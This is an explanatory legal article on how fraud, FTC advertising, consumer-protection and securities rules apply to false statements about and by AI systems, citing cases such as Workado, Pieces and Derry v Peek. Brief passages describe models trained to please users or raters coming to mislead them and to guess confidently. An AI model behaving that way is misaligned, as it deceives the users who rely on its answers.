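# Existing legal duties of accuracy and whether they can apply to AI developers and deployers

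## What a legal duty of accuracy consists of

A legal duty of accuracy is a rule under which someone who makes a false or misleading statement must compensate those it harmed, pay a penalty or stop making it. United States law has no general duty of this kind, though some scholars have proposed one for the makers of language models. It has narrower duties, each tied to a particular relationship: advertiser and consumer, company and investor, seller and buyer, professional and client. Legislators and judges shaped nearly all of them before AI could answer questions fluently, and lawyers disagree about how well they apply to it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general rules of tort (the law of civil wrongs), contract and fraud can govern AI with little change. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, found that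 there may be nobody liable for some harmful AI output, because many of these rules depend on the speaker's state of mind.

An AI system usually involves two companies. The developer trains the model and supplies it, directly or through other firms. The deployer uses the model to serve customers, clients or the public. One company can do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### Claims about a system and answers by it

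A lawyer assessing any false statement should first find out whether it came from a company or from its AI system. A claim about the system is a statement that a company makes about its product, such as an advertised accuracy rate. An answer is a statement that the system produces for a user, and a hallucination is a false answer presented as fact.

Henderson and colleagues give an example of each from ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI advertised it in Google's app store as a source of "Instant Answers", which a reader might take to mean correct answers. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and one of the paper's three authors, had been liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Somebody at OpenAI wrote the advertisement for prospective users, so a court or regulator can ask what that person knew and what evidence the company had. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the statement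 about Lemley or saw it before the user did, and the person it could injure was not the user.

The truth of a company's claim about its system is largely separate from the truth of any one answer the system gives. If a company advertises that its system answers 95 questions in 100 correctly and the real figure is 80, the claim is false, even towards a customer who received only correct answers. If the real figure is 95, the claim is true, and a customer who received one of the five wrong answers needs another ground for complaint.

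An AI system's answer can also become a person's own statement when that person repeats it as fact. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned an attorney who had cited nonexistent cases from ChatGPT in a brief. By submitting the brief, the attorney had made those citations their own representations to the court.

### The parts of the duty

After classifying the statement, the lawyer identifies the speaker, which is the first part of the duty. An AI system is not a person, has no money and cannot be sued, so the lawyer looks to a company or a user. For a claim about the system, the speaker is plainly the company that made the claim. The speaker of the system's answers is more open to dispute. American courts have held in copyright cases that when software responds automatically to a request, the user performs the act, not the operator. Henderson and colleagues nonetheless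 expect courts to treat the design of a system that answers prompts as the company's own act.

The Regional Court of Munich has already taken that view. According to the technology blog Techdirt, it issued a temporary injunction against Google in 2026 after the AI-written overview above Google's search results falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court classed the overview as Google's own content because it drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in August 2026 that under the federal hacking statute it is a person, not an AI agent, who does the "accessing". Techdirt remarks that the hard part is then working out which person. The ruling concerned conduct, but a false answer raises the same difficulty.

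The speaker must also have owed the duty to the person who complains. A seller's promise protects the buyer, while defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage a reputation, protects the person described, even if that person never used the system. Someone who only read a publication is in a weaker position. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for wrongly depicting a deadly mushroom as edible. Yet in *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997) the California Supreme Court let a student who was assaulted by a school administrator sue his former employers, whose falsely positive recommendations had led to his hiring. Henderson and colleagues discuss both cases and describe the case law as mixed.

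The next element is a false or misleading statement. A statement can mislead even if every word is accurate. For example, one system that could only quote from web pages answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting the part of a medical page headed "Do Not Do This". A false sentence also may not be a factual claim. If a user asks for a story about a robbery by a man called Brian Lee, the user knows that the sentence "Brian Lee committed a robbery" is fiction. The same sentence is an accusation if the user asked what crimes Brian Lee has committed.

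Most duties cover only material statements, meaning those likely to affect the recipient's decision. If a hotel's chatbot gives a guest the wrong cancellation deadline, the mistake is material, but getting the year the hotel opened wrong is not. Many duties also require reliance, which means that the guest must actually have acted on the wrong deadline because she believed it. Defamation is an exception, since the person harmed need not have believed the statement.

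A disclaimer, a notice that warns of errors or refuses responsibility for them, usually comes up in arguments about reliance. The company argues that a user who had fair warning should not have trusted the answer. Henderson and colleagues doubt that a general warning achieves much, because many users dismiss it as boilerplate and trained attorneys have trusted ChatGPT despite it. They add that the problem grows as systems improve, because a constant warning does not prepare users for the rare mistake once errors have fallen to a fraction of a percent.

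The complaining party must then show harm, which may be bodily injury, damage to property or reputation, or lost money. Courts are most cautious when the defendant was only careless and the harm is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. Regulators can often act before anyone is harmed.

### From intent to strict liability

The remaining element is the fault standard, which sets what someone must prove about the defendant's state of mind or conduct, beyond proving that the statement was false. Suppose a dealer assures a buyer that a used car has never been in an accident, when it has.

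A car dealer who falsely assures a buyer that a car has never been wrecked can be at fault in different ways. If he knows the assurance is false because he repaired the wreck himself, he acts with intent, which American lawyers also call scienter. If he knows that he has no idea of the car's history and gives the assurance anyway, he is reckless. He is negligent if he believes the assurance only because he didn't read the service record in the car, which a reasonable dealer would have read. If he did read the record but it was a skilful forgery, he is still liable if he wrote the assurance into the contract as a guarantee. This is strict liability, under which neither honesty nor care is a defence.

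Fraud covers false statements made recklessly but not those made only negligently, and the leading authority is an English case, *Derry v Peek* (1889). In February 1883 the directors of the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company issued a prospectus to sell shares, stating that a special Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam power instead of horses. The Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused consent except on certain portions of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit. They testified that they had believed consent was practically assured. One of them, a barrister named Wilde, knew the Act required it but reasoned that the Board had seen the plans and raised no objection. The trial judge believed the directors. The Court of Appeal still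 held them liable because they had no reasonable ground for their belief, but the House of Lords reversed that decision.

Lord Herschell, whose opinion became the standard statement of the law, held that fraud requires a false statement that the speaker knows is false, does not believe, or makes recklessly, without caring whether it is true or false. In each case the speaker lacks an honest belief in the statement, so a person who honestly believes a falsehood does not commit fraud by stating it, however poor his grounds. Motive is irrelevant, and a person who knowingly states a falsehood commits fraud even if he means no harm.

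Herschell warned, however, that a belief may be so baseless that a court concludes nobody really held it, and that someone who shuts his eyes to the facts, or purposely avoids inquiring into them, is as fraudulent as a liar. He reached the result "with some reluctance" because he thought people who invite the public to invest ought to check their statements, but he left it to the legislature to make such carelessness actionable. Parliament did so for prospectuses the following year.

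*Derry v Peek* remains good law in England, as LawTeacher, a legal education site, confirmed in March 2026. The rule is demanding because the claimant must prove that the speaker understood the statement in the sense that made it false, according to Maitland Chambers' summary of the 2010 judgment in *FoodCo UK LLP v Henry Boot Developments Ltd*. American fraud law likewise requires scienter. The rule is easy enough to apply to claims about an AI system. A founder is careless rather than fraudulent if they sincerely believe an untested accuracy figure, though they come close to fraud if they put off the test for fear of the result.

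### Why intent fits an answer badly

Answers are harder because of how a language model comes to give false ones. The model learns from a large body of text which words are likely to follow which, and generates its replies from those probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of training can be expected to lead to errors even when every sentence in the text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work them out from the rest of the text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays after this first stage of training is at least a fifth. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Further training can reduce such errors,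 but most tests of models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers also train models on the preferences of human raters, who, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), often favour confident answers over hedged ones.

Developers can therefore foresee that a model will give many false answers, but hardly ever which ones. Courts recognise no state of mind in the model, and Henderson and colleagues call the search for one largely fruitless. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) observes that the people who create or operate the model act intentionally in doing so. But they did not choose the sentence about Lemley and held no belief about it. This makes Lord Herschell's test hard to apply. A court would find nobody who lied, which points away from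 fraud, but it would also find nobody who honestly believed the answer, and if that were enough for fraud, every hallucination would be a fraud.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides. The maker chose how to shape and weight the die but did not choose any single roll. Hilbert concludes that responsibility attaches to the model's design rather than to individual outputs, so the questions are whether a reasonable alternative design existed and whether the company disclosed the known risks. This is a persuasive account of negligence or of a defective product. It is less useful for fraud, because Hilbert counts every deliberate design decision as a human intention, and a company can deliberately choose a training method while honestly hoping for true answers.

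Every developer knows that some of its system's answers are false, but that general knowledge may not be enough to establish intent. American courts have usually required something more specific. In copyright cases, a video site's general awareness that users might upload infringing material was not enough; the plaintiff had to show that the site knew of particular infringements or was wilfully blind, meaning that it took deliberate steps to avoid confirming what it strongly suspected. Henderson and colleagues think courts may well treat false answers the same way. A company may be liable if it learns that its system keeps repeating a particular falsehood and does nothing, but may not be if it knows only of a general problem. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over an answer linking him to fraud and embezzlement. PPC Land reports that he lost because he did not prove "actual malice",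 the American term for knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

An intent standard also gives an advantage to developers that never check for false answers, because a developer that reviews and corrects them builds up a record of what it knew. Lord Herschell's remark about shutting one's eyes limits that advantage only if courts apply it to ignorance of errors in general. Henderson and colleagues would drop the state-of-mind requirement for defamation by AI systems, but they would not impose strict liability, which they fear could shut down the industry. Negligence avoids much of the difficulty, since a court can compare the company's conduct with that of a reasonable company without deciding whether anyone believed the answer. Researchers have proposed a similar standard of "negligent falsehood" for AI.

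### Systems that a company designs to mislead

None of this protects a company that sets out to deceive. Suppose an insurer knows its policies cover flood damage but instructs its chatbot to tell callers they don't. The chatbot may word the message differently for every caller, but the insurer chose the falsehood and knew callers would be told it, like the maker of a one-sided die in Hilbert's comparison.

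The evidence of intent lies in instructions, training goals and internal messages. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts infer a developer's or deployer's intent from the purpose built into the system, much as they already infer a corporation's intent from objective evidence. Its example is a reward function (the score that training pushes a model to maximise) designed to get around copyright protections. Intent is easy to infer there, but a developer that rewards a model for pleasing users may end up with one that misleads them, and the reward function alone would not prove that anyone wanted this.

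One such allegation is now before the Delaware Superior Court, which refused on July 24, 2026 to dismiss the defamation suit *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately engineered bias against him into its AI model. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck took the allegation from the chatbot's own output, and Judge Meghan Adams declined to disregard it before any exchange of evidence. The ruling lends the theory little weight, because Delaware's pleading rules are unusually permissive, as the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) points out, and a chatbot's account of its own programming may itself be a hallucination.

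### What the developer and the deployer each control

If nobody meant to deceive, the question becomes who could have prevented the false answer or limited the damage. Hilbert groups the decisions behind an answer by the party that makes them, and the division below largely does the same.

| Decision | Usually taken by | Bearing on false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal and training text | Developer | How often the model errs, and on which subjects |
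| Testing and scoring | Developer | Whether guessing pays better than admitting uncertainty |
| Instructions to the model | Deployer | Which questions it takes on and which it declines |
| Sources it can consult | Deployer | Whether current and correct facts are at hand |
| Interface and warnings | Deployer | Whether users can see that an answer is doubtful |
| Audience and purpose | Deployer | Who acts on a mistake, and what it costs them |

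Developers have more means of limiting hallucination than its mathematics might suggest. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so a developer can try to use those signals to make the model decline to answer or add a caution. A deployer rarely has that kind of access to the model but can connect it to trustworthy documents. Henderson and colleagues warn that a system with good sources may still generate statements that none of them contain, and that a citation beside such a statement gives it false authority.

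The table's columns also overlap in practice. A developer that runs its own chatbot makes every decision in the table. A deployer that retrains a model on its own data takes over part of the developer's role, and Henderson and colleagues think the case for holding an outside party liable is stronger the more it has modified the system. Users also affect the output through what they ask and how persistently they press for an answer. Hilbert describes a person who asks a neutral question of a chatbot that a company runs as a health service and receives dangerous medical misinformation. The developer's choices about when the model should decline to answer, the model's tendency to hallucinate and the deployer's decision to use it for health advice all contributed, but the person cannot trace the answer to any setting that either company chose.

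## Advertising law and claims about how accurate an AI system is

The main United States rule on claims about an AI system is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces it. Private parties cannot sue under section 5, but competitors can sue under the federal Lanham Act, and each state has its own consumer-protection law.

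### The FTC's test for deception

Section 5 does not define deception. The FTC (1983) drew a three-element definition from its earlier cases and sent it to Congress in a letter, with two commissioners dissenting. The agency still uses that definition.

To show deception, the FTC must identify a representation, an omission or a practice. A representation can be express, like a printed accuracy rate, or implied by the advertisement as a whole. An omission counts if the missing information would have kept the claim from misleading people. For example, a company might advertise that its transcription software gets 97 words in 100 right. If it measured that rate on studio recordings but sells the software to emergency call centres, the advertisement may be deceptive even if the number is true.

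The representation must also be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it, so a figure that is fair in a brochure for doctors may mislead in one for their patients. When an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A seller is not liable for outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

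Fine print often doesn't correct a misleading claim. The FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline, and that a routine disclaimer may not cure a deceptive message. A footer saying that AI can make mistakes would do little to protect a company that promises 98 percent accuracy in its headline, because a reader can believe both statements and expect two mistakes in a hundred.

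Finally, the claim must be material. The FTC presumes this of express claims and of claims about a product's central characteristics, such as whether it works. An advertised accuracy rate usually fits both descriptions. The agency treats materiality and likely injury as the same thing, so it does not have to prove separately that any customer lost money.

None of these elements concerns the advertiser's state of mind. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception. The honest belief that cleared the directors of fraud in *Derry v Peek* would be no defence under section 5. Intent can only help the FTC's case, because the agency presumes that a reading is reasonable if the advertiser meant to convey it. The FTC needs to show only that the claim was likely to mislead,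 not that any customer believed it, and it can act on the day an advertisement appears.

### Evidence before the claim

An advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it, which is called substantiation. In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) reasoned that anyone who makes an objective claim also implies that they have a reasonable basis for it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. A company that advertises an untested accuracy rate therefore misleads its customers about its evidence, even if the rate later turns out to be right.

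The FTC can prove much more easily that an accuracy claim is unsubstantiated than that it is false. Proving that a claimed accuracy rate of 98 percent is false would require a measurement of the system, but the FTC can prove that the rate is unsubstantiated by asking for the company's evidence and showing that it is inadequate.

An advertiser that mentions its evidence, with words such as "tests prove", must have at least the evidence it mentions. A figure with a decimal point arguably implies a test as well, since nobody arrives at 98.3 percent by general impression. For other claims, the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering:

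- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable

If an app falsely claims that users like nine in ten of the films it recommends, the user wastes an evening, so a decent survey would probably be enough to support the claim. A claim that a program summarises hospital records without serious errors can affect treatment. Experts would expect clinicians to check a good sample of the summaries against the records, and the possible harm justifies the expense.

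The FTC may consider evidence that a company gathers after making a claim when it decides whether a case is worth bringing, whether gaps in the earlier evidence matter, and how broad an order should be. That evidence does not excuse a company that had no reasonable basis for the claim when it made it, although the agency concedes that suing over a claim since proved true is often inappropriate.

The FTC can challenge a claim as false or as unsubstantiated. Liability for a false claim is strict. The inquiry into substantiation resembles negligence, because it concerns how well the company checked the claim before making it.

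### Suits by competitors

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, also covers false advertising. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these suits to plaintiffs whose sales or business reputation the advertising had damaged, so a disappointed customer cannot bring one. Competitors and the FTC can both establish liability without proving intent.

The competitor's burden is heavier in other respects. The competitor must generally prove that the claim is false or misleading, not merely that the advertiser had no evidence for it. If the advertiser said that tests prove its claim, however, the competitor can win by showing that they do not. Courts usually presume that a literally false claim deceived buyers, but for a claim that is true but misleading, the competitor normally needs a consumer survey or similar evidence of how buyers understood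 it.

A rival AI developer is well placed to meet that burden, since it can run the same test on both systems and has a commercial reason to pay for it. The FTC is better placed than a rival to challenge a claim that nobody has tested.

### Where puffery ends

Neither law prohibits puffery, which is praise so vague or obviously exaggerated that ordinary buyers do not take it seriously. For example, a company may call its chatbot delightful. The FTC also declines to challenge most claims about taste or feel, and honest opinions whose basis consumers understand.

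An advertising claim is puffery unless a buyer would understand it as something that could be checked. Sayyed classifies "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion" as puffery in a criticism of the FTC's July 2026 proposal to treat some undisclosed steering of AI answers as deceptive. Any percentage is a checkable claim, and so is "hallucination-free", which a single false answer disproves.

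Context can turn a slogan from puffery into a factual claim. The FTC refused to excuse a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the seller's other exaggerated claims led buyers to take the phrase more seriously. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a Lanham Act case, a federal appeals court held that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a misleading factual claim beside advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it failed to prove that the claim mattered to buyers. By the same reasoning, an AI company that prints "the most reliable assistant" above a chart of test scores has probably made a claim about the scores.

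### Workado and the 98 percent detector

The FTC's clearest case on an AI accuracy rate concerns Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, which sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2025), Workado advertised from November 2022 to June 2024 that the tool was 98 percent accurate (98.3 percent in some places) on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also told users that the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. From September 2023, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

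Workado used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The students had put it online for anyone to use, with the word "academic" in its name. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado did not retrain the model or test it on marketing copy, which was most of what its customers submitted. It took the 98.3 percent figure from the students' published results on academic text.

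Those results also covered non-academic text, where the model did much worse. Its best overall accuracy was 74.5 percent, and it recognised only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts as AI-written. The FTC announced the second figure as the tool's "accuracy rate" in independent testing, and the head of its consumer protection bureau said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint is more exact than these statements. Tossing a coin would identify half of the AI-written texts, but it would also mislabel half of the human-written ones, so its overall accuracy would be only 50 percent. Neither measure supported the 98 percent claim. Anyone who drafts or challenges such a claim should still establish which measure it uses, because the 53 percent figure does not count human-written texts mislabelled as AI-written, the error that harms a student falsely accused of cheating.

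The FTC issued the final order on August 21, 2025, by a vote of 3 to 0. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no judge ruled on them, and it paid nothing. The FTC's *Decision and Order* allows Workado to make claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. Qualified people must produce that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts, and it must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. Timeliness matters for AI because a test of last year's model may be a poor guide to how this year's model performs.

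Workado must also keep its test data and records, email its subscribers about the settlement and file four annual compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require outside testing of Workado's tool. The agency declined, saying the duty to hold sufficient evidence already addressed the concern. American advertising law therefore leaves the choice of tester to the company, which must defend the result.

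### Other American cases

Three settlements from the same period concern broader claims about performance. In one of them, described in Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), DoNotPay had sold an online legal service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000, and the final order of January 2025 forbids it to make that comparison without evidence.

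Evolv sold AI security scanners to schools and other venues, advertising that they would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student, and that laptops had set off alarms. A settlement filed in November 2024 allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. IntelliVision advertised its facial-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias and trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for the bias claim and had used images of only about 100,000 people. The FTC's order against IntelliVision dates from January 2025.

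The agency did not need a new legal theory for any of these cases. Sayyed, who objects to much of the FTC's 2026 proposal, agrees that ordinary deception analysis applies when a company makes an express, checkable claim about its AI and cannot support it.

State law can also apply to claims about accuracy. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes and summaries for hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* gives the advertised figures as a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. Paxton's office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

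Pieces denied this, paid no penalty and complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. The public accounts give no corrected error rate, so the case is poor evidence of how often the software erred. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, the settlement requires Pieces to disclose how it defines and calculates any figure behind an accuracy claim, and to tell customers about harmful uses it knows of or reasonably could know of. A breach counts as initial proof that Pieces has violated the state's consumer-protection law.

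The duty to define the figure is important because a company can report a low rate of "severe" errors by defining severity narrowly. Reviewers would have to check roughly 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but that total does not show how many were checked.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

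Suppliers of legal research tools made an even bolder claim. These tools search a database of legal sources and use a language model to write an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read narrowly, this means only that each linked case exists. A busy lawyer could reasonably take it to mean that the cases also support the answer, and under the FTC's test the seller is liable if either meaning is false.

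*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study, tested the suppliers' claims. The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and put them to GPT-4 and to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They registered their method in advance and checked the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or cited a source for something the source did not support. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered accurately 42 percent of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the commercial tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of queries. In a separate study, general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58 percent of the time. The suppliers could probably have supported a claim that their tools make fewer errors than a general chatbot, but not a claim that they make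 none.

Later tests give better results for some products but do not establish how the products tested earlier perform now. In July 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT and three legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. *VLAIR* reports that the legal tools were 78 to 81 percent accurate when they gave an answer and ChatGPT 80 percent, and that all four scored higher than a group of lawyers without generative AI. But suppliers volunteered and could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing. The accuracy scores also cannot be compared directly with the Stanford hallucination rate, because the two studies used different questions and marking rules.

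*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight researcher-built systems on questions about EU data-protection law and Luxembourg civil law. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the reference material contradicted or did not support even one statement in it. The most reliable system, which used GPT-5, failed on 8 percent of the civil-law questions and 20 percent of the data-protection questions, and the least reliable failed on nearly half. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current products may hallucinate less often. A supplier that wants to advertise a lower rate needs a test of its current product, and the claim "hallucination-free" would still be false if that rate were above zero.

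### Italy and the missing warning

A company can also mislead consumers by saying too little about errors. In 2025, the Italian Competition Authority, which enforces consumer law as well, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for giving users too little warning of hallucinations. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, DeepSeek's earlier notice told users that they were dealing with an AI system whose replies were "for reference only". DeepSeek had not translated the notice into Italian.

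DeepSeek replied that no developer knows how to eliminate hallucinations. The authority accepted this, but the case concerned what DeepSeek had told users. On December 16, 2025, it closed the case in return for binding commitments, without a fine or a finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. DeepSeek had 90 days to put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box and another on the registration page, add a further warning to answers on legal, medical and financial matters, and translate its terms of use. It also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations.

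PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) notes that DeepSeek must report that it has taken these steps but need not show that errors have fallen. If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, the authority can reopen the case and fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. The authority also treated the decision to use a chatbot as commercial even when the service is free, so Italian consumer law covers free chatbots.

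The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to other companies' models. NOVA AI had to add a warning and make clear that it passes on other chatbots' answers without processing them. A deployer in Italy therefore cannot leave the warning to its suppliers. The remedy is modest, though, because users who know that answers may be wrong still do not know which answers are wrong or how often.

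### Whose claim it is, and what to ask a supplier

A developer is responsible for its own advertising, including what it tells business customers, as in the case of Pieces, whose customers were hospitals. A deployer is responsible for the claims it writes or repeats. The FTC acted against Workado, not the students, who had published the poor results along with the good ones. The duty to substantiate claims also applies to advertising agencies.

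Crediting the figure to the supplier is unlikely to be enough. If a clinic's website says that its diagnostic software is 96 percent accurate "according to the manufacturer", patients will still take the clinic to be vouching for the number. The records that Workado must keep and the disclosures that Texas required of Pieces are a good guide to what a deployer should obtain before it repeats a supplier's figure:

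- the exact definition of the figure, including what counts as an error and who decides whether an error is severe
- the full test report, with the date, the version of the model, the number of cases and separate results for each kind of error
- a description of the test material, the reasons for thinking it resembles the deployer's own use, and the steps taken to keep it out of the training data
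- any tests, studies or complaints that contradict the figure
- notice whenever the supplier changes the model, and permission to test the system independently and publish the results

The deployer should then test the system on its own material, because the supplier may never have seen the kind of questions the deployer's customers ask. If the supplier will not provide the evidence and the deployer cannot produce its own, the deployer should leave the figure out. A deployer can use good records to answer a charge that its claim was unsubstantiated, but they do not make a false claim lawful, and the FTC can still order a careful deployer to stop making one.

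## Securities law and what AI companies tell investors

A company that advertises its model's accuracy to customers usually tells investors the same thing, and separate federal statutes protect investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces these statutes, and investors who lost money can sue under some of them. The statutes' liability standards range from intent to strict liability.

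Suppose a company tells investors that its customer-service model answers 97% of questions correctly, when the true figure is 80%. Its liability depends mainly on where it made the claim and who brings the case.

| Provision | Where the false statement appears | Who can bring a civil case | Fault standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Anywhere, if connected with the purchase or sale of securities | The SEC, and investors who bought or sold | Intent or recklessness |
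| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | In an offer or sale of securities | The SEC | Negligence |
| Section 11, against the company | In a registration statement | Investors who bought the registered securities | None |
| Section 11, against directors and underwriters | In a registration statement | Investors who bought the registered securities | Negligence, but the defendant must prove that it took care |

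### Why the fault standards differ

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, forbids false statements of material fact and omissions that make other statements misleading. It can cover a press release, an interview or a social media post. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that investors suing under the rule must prove scienter. The statute behind the rule prohibits "manipulative or deceptive" devices, and the Court took those words to mean deliberate wrongdoing.

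The size of the potential damages is also a practical reason not to impose liability for carelessness alone. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) allows courts to presume that people who trade in an efficient market rely on a company's public statements, because the market price reflects them. Everyone who bought at an inflated price can therefore join one lawsuit, including people who never heard the statement. If carelessness were enough, one badly checked sentence could cost a company billions of dollars.

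Lower courts also accept recklessness, which they usually define as an extreme departure from ordinary care. A chief executive who quotes the 97 percent figure after seeing a test that found 80 percent has scienter, and one who quotes it knowing nobody has tested the model is probably reckless. An executive who repeats a wrong number reported by engineers is at most negligent. Since *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), investors must also allege facts that make scienter at least as likely as an innocent explanation, and must do so before they can demand internal documents.

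Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to people who offer or sell securities. Its second paragraph forbids obtaining money through a false statement, and its third forbids practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC can enforce both paragraphs without proving scienter, because they describe the effect on the buyer and not the seller's state of mind. Most courts do not let investors sue under section 17(a), so a company that was merely negligent can face SEC penalties under it but usually not a class action.

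Section 11 of the same Act covers the registration statement, which a company files with the SEC before it sells securities to the public. If the statement contains a material falsehood when it takes effect, a buyer can sue the company without proving intent or negligence, and usually without proving reliance. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described the company's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Congress went further than Parliament, which had responded to *Derry v Peek* by making directors liable only for carelessness.

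The issuer knows its own business better than any buyer does, and it receives the money. Congress also limited strict liability to one document, judged at one moment, and capped each buyer's recovery at the offering price. The issuer can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the falsehood made the price fall.

Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the securities, can escape liability for a false statement by proving due diligence, meaning that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. They can rely more freely on sections that a named expert has certified, such as audited accounts. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York rejected the defence of underwriters who had accepted management's answers without checking them against the company's records. An underwriter who sees a claim of 97 percent accuracy should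 therefore at least read the test report. The defence gives the people best placed to question management a financial reason to do so.

### Which developers face Section 11

Section 11 applies only to companies that sell registered securities, and the leading American developers that specialise in AI were private until 2026. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, went public in June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Both companies now face strict liability for any material falsehood in the registration statements for those offerings.

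Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed its registration statement, which had not yet taken effect. According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), the company set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for retail investors. These investors depend heavily on the registration statement because few of them can question management or test a model at scale.

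OpenAI had also filed by June, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*, but Parekh now expects its shares to reach the market in 2027. A filing creates no Section 11 liability until it takes effect. Before then, people who invest in OpenAI privately can sue under Rule 10b-5, and the SEC can act under Section 17(a).

Section 11 applies again when established public companies, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, sell new registered shares or bonds. Their registration statements normally incorporate their latest annual and quarterly reports, so an accuracy claim in an annual report can become subject to strict liability. A buyer must still trace the securities to the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing is difficult once insiders have sold unregistered shares into the same market.

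### Testing a sentence about reliability

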